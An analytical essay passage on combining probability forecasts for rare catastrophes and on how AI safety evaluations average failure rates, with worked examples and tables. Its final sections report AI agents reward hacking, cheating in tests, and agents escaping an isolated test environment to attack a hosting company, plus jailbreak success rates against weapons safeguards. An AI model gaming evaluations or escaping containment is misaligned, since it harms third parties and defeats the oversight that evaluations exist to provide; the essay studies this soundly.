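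A simulated epidemic that grew exponentially and then declined produced the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.62. When growth was linear before the fall, the correlation was +0.61, so a sudden fall alone does not explain the result. Merrill and colleagues also found negative correlations for COVID-19, US house prices and hyperinflation, but they had chosen these cases because they knew the growth had ended. Their measles data avoid this selection by covering 1,339 seasons in individual US states and territories between 1928 and 1962. In these data, the correlation for the CRPS fell from +0.64 two weeks ahead to −0.41 at 20 weeks, while the Brier score showed little relationship with capability. Influenza, which grew less steeply, showed no clear reversal.

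In the measles results, the more capable models' high upper estimates were closer to the actual peaks in severe seasons but worsened their CRPS in the many ordinary ones. A health agency that picked the model with the best average CRPS could therefore choose one that does worse in the seasons when hospitals are most likely to be overwhelmed.

Merrill and colleagues recommend that evaluators use the CRPS or the log score, or calculate Brier scores at several high thresholds. These methods would have exposed the failure they found, but would not test forecasts of rarer tail outcomes, because the highest value their models gave was the 90th percentile. To test a model's forecast for the worst one case in 1,000, an evaluator has to ask for that value and then check it against thousands of outcomes.

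## Combining forecasts by mean, median or geometric mean

After a platform decides which forecasts to accept, it has to combine them into one number. The usual methods give similar answers when all the forecasts lie between about 10% and 90%, but for rare events they can differ by a factor of ten or more. A reader who sees only the aggregate forecast can't tell how far apart the forecasters were or how much the result depends on the method.

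### The formulas

For *n* forecasts *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the arithmetic mean is

mean = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

If *n* is even, the median is the mean of the middle two forecasts. A trimmed mean drops the *k* lowest and *k* highest forecasts and averages the remaining *n* − 2*k*.

The geometric mean of odds starts by converting each forecast into odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*). It then multiplies the odds, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability:

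*O* = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

*p* = *O* / (1 + *O*)

Taking the geometric mean of the odds is equivalent to averaging their logarithms. For forecasts of 10% and 50%, the mean is 30% and the geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability, is 25%. For forecasts of 10% and 0.1%, the results are 5.05% and 1.04%.

Odds are necessary because geometric means of probabilities are inconsistent. If two people put the chance of an event at 1% and 30%, the geometric mean of those probabilities is 5.5%. The geometric mean of their probabilities that it won't happen, 99% and 70%, is 83.2%. These two results add up to 88.7%, whereas the probabilities obtained from the geometric mean of odds always add up to 100%.

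### Seven forecasts of a nuclear strike on London

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) published seven members' estimates of the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London in October 2022, during Russia's war in Ukraine. The estimates, which differed by up to a factor of a million, were 1%, 0.1251%, 0.12%, 0.1%, 0.056%, 0.0144% and 0.000001%.

The group dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the other five. The table compares this method with the standard ones and shows what would have happened if the lowest forecaster had not taken part or if the highest had said 10%. The trimmed mean in the table drops one forecast from each end.

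| Method | All seven forecasts | Without the lowest | Highest raised to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.20% | 0.24% | 1.49% |
| Median | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.083% | 0.10% | 0.083% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.020% | 0.10% | 0.028% |
| Samotsvety's method | 0.066% | 0.096% | 0.066% |

The forecast of 1% accounts for 71% of the mean. The lowest forecast has a similarly strong effect on the geometric mean, which rises fivefold without it and would have been zero if that forecaster had entered 0%. If a strike killed a million people, the expected deaths would be about 2,000 using the mean and 200 using the geometric mean. Using the geometric mean therefore lowers the estimate of expected deaths by 90% without excluding any forecast.

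Giving the lowest forecast so much influence is hard to justify. A chance of 0.000001% a month corresponds to one strike in about eight million years if every month were as tense as that one. No record could support such a figure, and it allows almost no chance that the forecaster's reasoning is wrong. Nobody could say whether 0.0001% would have been a better estimate, yet that change alone would nearly double the geometric mean.

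Dropping the extremes doesn't fully solve this problem. Samotsvety points out that the minimum still matters after trimming, because removing a low forecaster altogether changes which of the others counts as the lowest. The group also warns that its results were sensitive to each forecast because it had so few forecasts.

Samotsvety also estimated the chance of the strike in three steps. It put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month at 5.3%, the chance that nuclear conflict would then spread beyond Ukraine within another month at 2.5%, and the chance that a weapon would hit London within a month of that at 14%. Multiplying these gives 0.019%, less than a third of the group's direct estimate of 0.066%. The product should have been higher than the direct estimate, since it allows up to a month for each step.

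Trimming removed forecasts of 27%, 30% and 99.85% from the three steps. With ordinary means, the steps become 8.2%, 8.6% and 30%, and the product is 0.21%. The choice of average changed the answer elevenfold, much more than the choice between asking one question and asking three.

The probability mattered to people deciding whether to leave the city. Samotsvety estimated that a reader who stayed for the next one to three months would lose an expected 2 to 300 hours of life, and guessed that most readers would lose more by moving. The range combines a calculation that used all the members' forecasts with one that used only the aggregates. Nuño Sempere, a member of the group, preferred the second calculation, perhaps because dropping the extremes filters out the least accurate forecasts. That is a reasonable guess, but there is no way to confirm it from the forecasts alone.

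### Extremizing and its reference point

An average of several forecasts is often too cautious. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, explain that this can happen even if every forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that events they call 20% likely happen 20% of the time. Each forecaster knows only part of the evidence, and someone who knew all of it could be more confident. Extremizing tries to correct for this by moving the aggregate forecast further from a reference point. In terms of odds, the formula is

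*O*ₙₑᵥᵥ = *O*ᵣₑ𝒻 × (*O* / *O*ᵣₑ𝒻)^*d*

*O* is the aggregate before the adjustment, *O*ᵣₑ𝒻 is the odds at the reference point, and *d* is an exponent greater than 1. The usual reference point is 50%, where the odds are 1 and the formula simplifies to *O*^*d*.

For rare events, the reference point can matter more than the exponent. With an exponent of 1.5, pushing the geometric mean for London away from 50% lowers it from 0.020% to about 0.0003%. The reference point could instead be the base rate, the probability before anyone considers the particular circumstances. If the base rate for such a month is 1 in 100,000, the geometric mean is well above it, so the adjustment raises the forecast to about 0.09%, more than 300 times the other result. If the base rate is 1 in 1,000, the adjustment lowers the forecast to 0.009%.

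Satopää and colleagues use a coin example to show why the right adjustment depends on what each forecaster knows. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket with one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see a flip of the drawn coin come up heads, and each correctly puts the chance that it is two-headed at 2/3. The best aggregate is also 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips. The forecasts are identical either way, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can always be right.

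To make the event rare, suppose the basket holds 999 fair coins and one two-headed coin. After seeing one flip come up heads, each of the two forecasters gives odds of 2 to 999, or about 0.2%, that the coin is two-headed. If they saw different flips, the correct combined odds are 4 to 999, or about 0.4%. An exponent of 2 gives these odds if the reference point is the base rate of 1 in 1,000. With 50% as the reference point, the same exponent gives 0.0004%, far below the base rate, even though both forecasters saw evidence for the two-headed coin.

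*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) defines extremizing as moving a forecast away from the base rate. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% one by this definition. If extremeness is measured from 50% instead, the 30% forecast is more extreme.

They also distinguish between private information, which only one expert has, and shared information, which all the experts have but the person combining their forecasts lacks. For example, two engineers start from the same record of one failure in 1,000 trials. Each then privately observes three failures in another 1,000 trials and forecasts 4/2,000, or 0.2%. The combined evidence is seven failures in 3,000 trials, or 0.233%. Averaging the two forecasts gives 0.2% because it counts the shared record twice. Extremizing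 corrects this by moving the average further from the shared record's 0.1%.

Shared information weakens the case for extremizing. If both engineers had observed the same second set of trials, 0.2% would already be correct. Suppose they share those trials and each also privately observes one failure in another 1,000. Each forecasts 5/3,000, or 0.167%, but the combined evidence gives 6/4,000, or 0.15%. The average is too far from the base rate, so the right correction moves it closer. Lichtendahl and colleagues call this anti-extremizing, and note that real experts often share training and use similar models.

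Extremizing is justified when forecasters have largely separate evidence and there is a credible base rate to move away from. The London forecasters were following the same war, mostly through public information, and nobody knows the base rate for a nuclear strike in such a month, so there is little reason to extremize their forecasts. Pushing them away from 50% would be a serious error.

### Forecasts of human extinction from AI

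The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced even larger disagreements than the London question. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that the median probability of AI causing human extinction, or reducing the population below 5,000, by 2100 was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. For a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%.

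The medians hide most of the disagreement within the tournament. Leaving out forecasts of exactly zero, the middle 90% of all participants' forecasts for AI extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. The highest was 92%. Converting each forecast into a constant annual risk from 2023 to 2100 gives these aggregates:

| Method | Annual risk of extinction from AI | Expected deaths a year among 8 billion people |
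|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.120% | 9,600,000 |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1,030,000 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.00548% | 440,000 |

The mean is 9 times the median and 22 times the geometric mean. Seven participants, six of them superforecasters, forecast exactly zero. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so the calculation had to leave these forecasts out or replace them with a small positive number. The choice of replacement matters less here than it would for London because there are more participants. Using 10⁻¹² a year instead of 10⁻⁶ for all seven would lower the geometric mean by a factor of about 1.8.

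Because nobody can yet check the accuracy of forecasts for 2100, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting what other superforecasters and experts would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. The 20% of superforecasters who did this best had a median forecast of 0.088% for extinction from AI. The top 20% of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24%. A platform that admitted only these participants would lower the superforecasters' median by a factor of 4 and the experts' by a factor of 12.

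Reciprocal scores are a poor reason to exclude the more worried participants. Superforecasters did better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, and knowing colleagues' opinions is weak evidence of knowing the risk. Hadshar, however, thinks it plausible that reciprocal scores reflect general accuracy, in which case the lower estimates should get more weight.

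The two groups would probably still disagree if they expected AI to progress at the same speed. In a survey after the tournament, participants also estimated the risk assuming that artificial general intelligence (cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or transform the world to a comparable degree) arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high.

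### Accuracy on resolved questions

The strongest evidence for the geometric mean and the median comes from questions whose answers are known. The next table compares five methods on 899 such yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily. Lower scores are better. The exponent for extremizing depends on the number of forecasters and approaches 1.73 as that number grows.

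| Method | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Geometric mean, extremized from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Geometric mean, extremized from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The geometric mean beats the median and the mean on both scores, and extremizing improves it further, especially with 36% as the reference point. But 36% is the share of these same questions that resolved "yes", which nobody could have known in advance. The benefit of extremizing may also shrink over time. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much better calibrated afterwards, so an extremizing exponent fitted to the older forecasts could make newer ones overconfident.

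Weighting recent forecasts more heavily mattered more than the choice of average. The unweighted geometric mean had a log loss of 0.410, worse than the weighted mean's 0.392.

These results don't show which method is best for a tail outcome, because more than a third of the events they cover happened. With 1,000 independent questions like the one about London, the chance that none of the events happened would be 14% if the mean of 0.20% were right for each question, and 82% if the geometric mean of 0.020% were right. A thousand questions without a "yes" would therefore favour the geometric mean, but only by about six to one.

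Another advantage of the median is that a few careless or dishonest answers can barely move it. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median improved accuracy on resolved questions by roughly one standard deviation over individual participants. A few answers that are much too high have little effect on the geometric mean, but someone who wants to hide a danger can lower it sharply by entering a tiny probability.

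There is also a theoretical argument for the geometric mean of odds, which is equivalent to averaging log odds. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, describe this as the best choice, in a certain sense, for minimising log loss. Suppose one expert says 10%, another says 50%, and a decision-maker picks one of the two forecasts at random. The expected log loss is 1.498 if the event happens and 0.399 if it doesn't. Using the geometric mean of odds, 25%, reduces both by about 0.11, and no other forecast guarantees as large an improvement. For the Brier score, the mean, 30%, guarantees the largest improvement.

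This worst-case argument requires no assumption about which expert is right. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the probability of the event is 30%, which is the mean forecast. Both scores are proper, so the mean then has the best expected score on each.

### Rival models and expected harm

The case for the mean starts from that assumption. Suppose the experts use rival models, only one of which is correct, and model *i* is correct with probability *w*ᵢ. Then

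P(event) = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Weighting the experts' probabilities equally gives their ordinary mean. Multiplying that mean by the harm gives the same expected harm as calculating a figure for each expert and averaging the results. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The mean is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

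The choice between the mean and the geometric mean can decide whether anyone acts. If one engineer puts the chance that a dam above a town will fail this year at 10% and another puts it at one in a million, the mean is 5% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.033%. If the second engineer lowers the estimate to one in 10 billion, the mean stays at 5% but the geometric mean falls to 0.0003%. Residents who don't know which engineer is right have no reason to feel a hundred times safer after the change. The mean of *n* forecasts is never lower than the highest forecast divided by *n*, but the geometric mean has no such lower limit.

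By the same reasoning, if exactly one forecaster is right about London and the other six have equal chances of being that one, the geometric mean of 0.020% is the correct probability only if the lowest forecaster has a 92% chance of being right. Dropping the 1% forecast and weighting the rest equally would still give 0.069%.

Supporters of the geometric mean would object that forecasters usually aren't rival models, since each may have already weighed every theory they know. An unusually low forecast can also reflect knowledge that others lack. If the second engineer had watched a crew repair the fault that worried the first, the right answer would be close to one in a million, and the mean would be badly wrong. The mean also barely responds to the strength of such evidence. If an outsider forecasts 10% and an insider lowers their forecast from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the mean stays at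 about 5%, while the geometric mean falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

Each description fits some groups of forecasters. On AI extinction, two groups disagree by a factor of six even when they assume the same date for advanced AI, so it is at least as plausible that forecasters hold rival models as that the most confident ones have extra information. Someone estimating expected harm should therefore use the mean, perhaps with unequal weights, and check how much of it comes from one or two people. A forecaster who typed 90% by mistake would also dominate the mean, so it is worth asking those people for their reasons before publishing.

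The mean also has the advantage of adding up across separate hazards. Suppose three forecasters each put the total risk from three mutually exclusive hazards at 3%, but each attributes all of it to a different hazard. The median for every hazard is zero, so the medians add up to zero. The mean for each hazard is 1%, so the means add up to the agreed total of 3%. A similar effect may have occurred in the tournament, where superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and other natural causes added up to 0.47%, while their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. Causes outside these four categories may explain part of the gap.

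The mean can still mislead when the harm doesn't rise in proportion to the probability. Suppose the dam engineers had given annual failure risks of 10% and 0.1%, and the town wants to know whether the dam will last a century. It almost certainly won't if the first engineer is right, and it has a 90% chance if the second is. If each engineer is equally likely to be right, the dam has about a 45% chance of lasting. Averaging the annual risks first gives 5.05%, which implies only a 0.6% chance of lasting. The town should work out the consequences of each forecast and average those.

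The best method therefore depends on what the aggregate forecast is for. Good evidence supports the geometric mean of odds for a platform that wants good scores on ordinary questions. A platform that publishes a headline figure from anonymous users may prefer the median, because a small group can't easily manipulate it. An insurer or emergency planner who will multiply the probability by a loss needs something close to the mean. Readers can't tell from any of these numbers that one forecaster in seven put the chance of a strike at 1%, so a warning system should also publish the range of forecasts, or at least the highest ones.

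### When averages do not converge

In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (April 2026) argued that consulting more experts can make an averaged point forecast worse, although adding forecasters is supposed to make an average more stable. A point forecast is an expert's single best estimate of a quantity, such as the size of a volcanic eruption. The errors in such forecasts appear to have very fat tails, meaning that enormous errors are rare but frequent enough to dominate the average.

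An earlier conference paper illustrates the problem with random numbers. Draw numbers evenly between 0 and 1 and their average soon settles near 0.5. Now replace each number *u* with 1/*u*, so that 0.1 becomes 10 and 0.001 becomes 1,000. The chance that a draw exceeds *x* is 1/*x*, which falls so slowly that the theoretical mean is infinite:

∫₀¹ (1/*u*) d*u* = ∞

However many draws have been averaged, a larger value will eventually occur and raise the average again. Deleting it as an outlier would make the remaining draws look normal, but such values are a regular feature of the distribution.

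*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 10,189 forecasts by 698 experts on 40 panels. The experts gave a median and a 90% range for quantities whose true values were known or later became known. The relative error, |forecast − true value| / true value, had such fat tails that its average kept growing as more forecasts were included. Averaging the experts' medians was barely better than choosing an expert at random.

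Combining the experts' whole distributions produced far smaller errors than averaging their medians. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2021) compared methods on 49 panels. Averaging the experts' medians gave a mean error of 1,472 times the true value. Combining their distributions with equal weights and using the median of the result gave a mean error of 3.8 times the true value. Giving more weight to experts who had performed well on test questions reduced the mean error to 2.2 times the true value.

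The figure of 1,472 exaggerates how bad a typical averaged forecast was. Dividing an error by the true value makes it enormous when that value is close to zero, and one averaged forecast in the 40-panel data was wrong by eight orders of magnitude. A few such cases can account for most of the mean error. But the average error kept growing even when Cooke left out quantities with true values below 0.1, so near-zero values don't explain the whole problem.

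Some human judgements have thinner tails. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* also finds that errors are more extreme than a normal distribution would predict, but most of its estimates lie between a normal distribution and one with moderately fatter tails, for which averages do converge. It recommends combining point estimates by averaging their mean and median. Someone combining point forecasts should therefore check the record of similar forecasts before assuming that a larger panel will help.

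Cooke's warning does not apply directly to forecasts of yes-or-no events. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so their mean can't grow without limit. A probability for such an event also defines a complete distribution, with *p* on "yes" and 1 − *p* on "no", so combining the experts' distributions with equal weights means taking the arithmetic mean of their probabilities. His results therefore don't justify replacing the mean of the London forecasts with a median.

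They matter more when the question is how bad an event would be. Suppose three experts forecast the number of deaths in an outbreak:

| Forecast | Experts A and B (each) | Expert C | Equal-weight combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 100 | 50,000 | Between 100 and 1,000 |
| Chance of more than 1,000 deaths | 5% | 90% | 33% |
| Chance of more than 100,000 deaths | 0.1% | 30% | 10% |

The mean of the three medians is 16,733, which none of the experts considers typical. The median of the medians is 100, which removes expert C's warning. The combined distribution has a fairly low median but keeps a one-in-ten chance of more than 100,000 deaths, so a hospital can plan for the ordinary case without losing sight of the risk of a severe one.

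Even when experts give whole distributions, the way an analyst combines them can remove part of the tail. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, notes that averaging probabilities is the most common approach, but that averaging quantiles (such as percentiles) can produce sharper and better-calibrated forecasts. If experts A and B each put the 90th percentile at 500 deaths and expert C puts it at 200,000, averaging the quantiles gives 67,000. Averaging the probabilities with equal weights gives a 90th percentile slightly above 100,000. The quantile average may score better over many ordinary outbreaks, but it would lead the hospital to prepare for a smaller disaster.

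## Average failure rates in AI safety evaluations

Most published safety scores for AI models are also averages, but of test results rather than opinions. A platform that averages forecasts can publish the highest one alongside the average, but a safety test often has no equivalent figure because each answer is reduced to a pass or a fail before averaging.

### How a safety score is made

A tester starts with prompts sorted into risk categories, such as self-harm or hate speech. The model answers each prompt, and a judge model marks each answer as safe or unsafe. The tester may discard some runs as invalid or cap severity grades. The share of failures in each of the *k* categories then goes into an average:

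failure rate = (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₖ) / *k*

Benchmarks typically take one answer per prompt, as Broadwater explains in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026). They often set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. The safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024 gives 1 for a safe answer, 0.5 for a refusal or partial compliance, and 0 for an unsafe answer. A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon can therefore get the same score as one that explains part of the process.

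The average also depends on how categories are weighted. Suppose a model fails 5 of 500 prompts about hate speech and 10 of 20 about chemical weapons. Its failure rate is 25.5% if each category counts equally and 2.9% if each prompt does.

When failures are rare, the judge's mistakes can account for most of the score. If the true failure rate is *p*, and the judge catches a share *s* of the failures but wrongly fails a share *e* of the safe answers, then

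measured rate = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*e*

If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly fails 0.5% of safe answers would report a failure rate of 0.51%. About 98% of the reported failures would be false alarms. If the true rate rose tenfold, the reported rate would rise only to 0.59%.

Developers often publish separate results for different dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate evaluations for jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass safeguards), prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that the model reads), deception and many other problems. Separate results let readers see which categories a model handles poorly, but a rare severe failure can still go unnoticed in a category's average, just as it can in an overall average.

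### Asking the same question many times

Suppose two models each give unsafe answers 1% of the time on a set of 100 prompts. Model A has a 1% chance of giving an unsafe answer to every prompt, while model B always gives one to the same prompt and never to the others. Asking one randomly chosen prompt 100 times gives a 63% chance of at least one unsafe answer from A and a 1% chance from B. Asking all 100 prompts once gives the same 63% chance with A but is certain to produce an unsafe answer from B. A test with one answer per prompt would typically show about one unsafe answer for each model.

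Broadwater's April 2026 study compared such shallow tests with much deeper ones. It used about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, five for each risk category, and four models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-20B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3N E4B. The shallow test took three answers per prompt at a temperature of zero. The deep test took 100 at zero, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

In the shallow test, most models' average scores were near or above 0.85 out of 1 in each of three broad risk groups. All three answers passed for 82% of model-prompt pairs. Three models failed about 7% to 11% of the time, and the fourth failed 32% of the time.

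In the deep test, models with similar benchmark scores differed up to twofold in how often they failed, and their ranking changed. Many prompts that had looked safe led to failures some of the time, and for some prompts the same model alternated between refusing and complying. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilized only after 20 to 50 answers.

The twofold difference is less surprising than it sounds, because a small gap in scores can double the failure rate. If every answer is either safe or unsafe, scores of 0.96 and 0.92 correspond to failure rates of 4% and 8%. Broadwater also warns that the benchmark scores and the failure rates are not directly equivalent. The four models are well behind the leading ones of 2026, so the study is better evidence about testing methods than about the safety of current systems.

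Broadwater concludes that shallow tests systematically underestimate risk. For the average failure rate, this doesn't follow if answers are independent, as the study assumes. Suppose 200 prompts each have a 5% chance of producing an unsafe answer:

| Answers per prompt | Expected failures | Expected failure rate | Prompts expected to fail at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 of 600 | 5% | 29 of 200 |
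| 100 | 1,000 of 20,000 | 5% | 199 of 200 |

Taking more answers per prompt reveals many more prompts that can fail, but it doesn't change the expected average failure rate. Its main benefit is a better estimate of each prompt's failure rate. If one of the 200 prompts is a request for help with a chemical weapon, a tester who takes three answers has an 86% chance of seeing no failure on it. With 100 answers, that chance is 0.6%.

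### Humanity's First Exam

Evaluations can score consistency itself. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures how consistently models answer easy questions correctly, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four versions of the same task. Eighteen models answered every question six times, and a judge model compared the answers with a reference.

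If *c* of the six answers to a question are correct, the probability that four of them, drawn at random, are all correct is

*C*(*c*, 4) / *C*(6, 4)

where *C*(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. A model that gets five out of six right has an average of 83%, but this probability is only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the probabilities for the four versions gives the chance that all 16 answers in a family are correct.

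The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When all 16 answers to a question had to be correct, they averaged 86%. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the single-try accuracy raised to the 16th power, the expected result if every answer had the same independent chance of being right.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct if errors were spread evenly |
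|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models did better than the figures in the last column because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it got right only some of the time. The single-try average does not show this split.

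Small differences in average scores can also become large differences in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be correct. Part of this gap arose because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, and Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because the questions are harmless. Without that penalty, its consistency score would have been 67.4%.

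The exam overstates how often these models make simple mistakes, because its designers kept only questions that at least one model got wrong. Miscounting mugs is not a safety failure, but the same arithmetic applies to safety. An AI agent that acts safely in 99.9% of its steps has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an unsafe one, if the steps are independent.

### What zero failures can rule out

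A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance that *n* independent trials are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher failure rate, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

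| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion similar queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |

These are upper limits, not forecasts, and the true number of failures could be zero. One failure in the test would raise the limit from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so a perfect record and a nearly perfect one differ less than they seem to.

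Kelly and colleagues print such a limit next to a perfect score. In their exam, 14 of the 18 models were certain to give at least one correct answer in every family when allowed 16 tries. The reported range for these models is 97.3% to 100%. With 136 families, the 3/*n* rule puts the lower end at 97.8%. The published figure is slightly lower because it comes from a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% between the two ends.

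The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the judge catches every failure, but safety tests often violate these assumptions. If 1,000 answers come from asking 100 prompts ten times each, and the model always reacts to a given prompt the same way, the test contains only 100 independent trials and the limit is 3%. If the judge catches only 60% of failures, 1,000 clean independent trials allow a failure rate of up to 0.5%.

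The test prompts must also resemble what people will ask. Suppose the model always fails on a type of request that makes up 1 in 10,000 queries. A random sample of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing no such request, yet the model would fail 100,000 times in a billion queries. This 0.01% failure rate is still below the 0.3% limit. The limit would no longer hold if attackers discovered the weakness and sent that request repeatedly, or if the model behaved better in tests than in use.

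Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Methods such as importance sampling and extrapolation can estimate lower rates with fewer trials, but they need further assumptions.

### How often people ask and how much harm an answer does

Even an accurate failure rate on test prompts says little about how many failures will occur in use, because people ask some kinds of question far more often than others. The review of 210 safety benchmarks by Yu and colleagues, from January 2026, proposes a correction:

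frequency of failures in use = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

The review applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using refusal rates from AIR-BENCH 2024 and shares of real queries from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
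| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

The last column applies the formula to the other two columns. The review's own figures, equivalent to about 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, do not fit its formula and rank the two categories in the wrong order.

Yu and colleagues emphasise that refusal rates are similar across categories while exposure differs by orders of magnitude. These rates differ more than they appear to, since the model failed almost nine times as often on violence as on self-harm. But most of the 800-fold difference in exposure between self-harm and sexual content comes from how often people make each kind of request. The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts, which may be wrong if most real requests are milder.

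Weighting by frequency still hides tail outcomes. Sexual content accounts for 85% of the failures in the table, and self-harm for 0.1%. If a self-harm failure did 1,000 times as much harm as a sexual content failure, self-harm would contribute 11,000 units of expected harm per million queries, compared with 9,014 for sexual content. An indicator must include both frequency and severity to reflect this difference.

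Of the 210 benchmarks in the review, only 36 distinguish between levels of harm. Of those, 14 give a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on the developers' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason.

Coverage is just as uneven. The review classes 170 benchmarks as tests of known risks with preset triggers and only 2 as searches for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Only 72 list the risks they leave out. A danger that no prompt tests for has no weight in the average.

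### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan launched its tracker in December 2026, and it is a good current example of a summary built from rates. Besides the cheating score, it reports how often a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
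| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The tracker accounts for severity by sorting its benchmarks into four catastrophic risk areas (chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and five general ones, such as bias and data protection. Readers can see which rates to worry about most, but not how severe the failures within one benchmark were.

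Reward hacking, which belongs to the loss-of-control area, can be far worse than deleting another team's file. Faisal reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the tracker's score, such an attack would count as only one run with cheating.

The rates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, which almost reaches both GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% and Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0%. A score near 4% could come from a model that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, or from one that cheats 4% of the time in all of them. Gray Swan publishes results for each test environment, which helps readers tell these cases apart.

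A similar uncertainty affects the weapons figures. If every attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 51% chance of getting past GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards. If the 1.4% came instead from a few requests that always get past the safeguards, repeating any other request would achieve nothing. According to Faisal, Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so a rate for one attempt probably understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

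### Whether minor cheating predicts severe harm

The rate of minor failures could still be a useful warning of severe ones. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on unimportant tasks is a sign of worse problems where the stakes are higher. Some evidence supports this. Faisal cites Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

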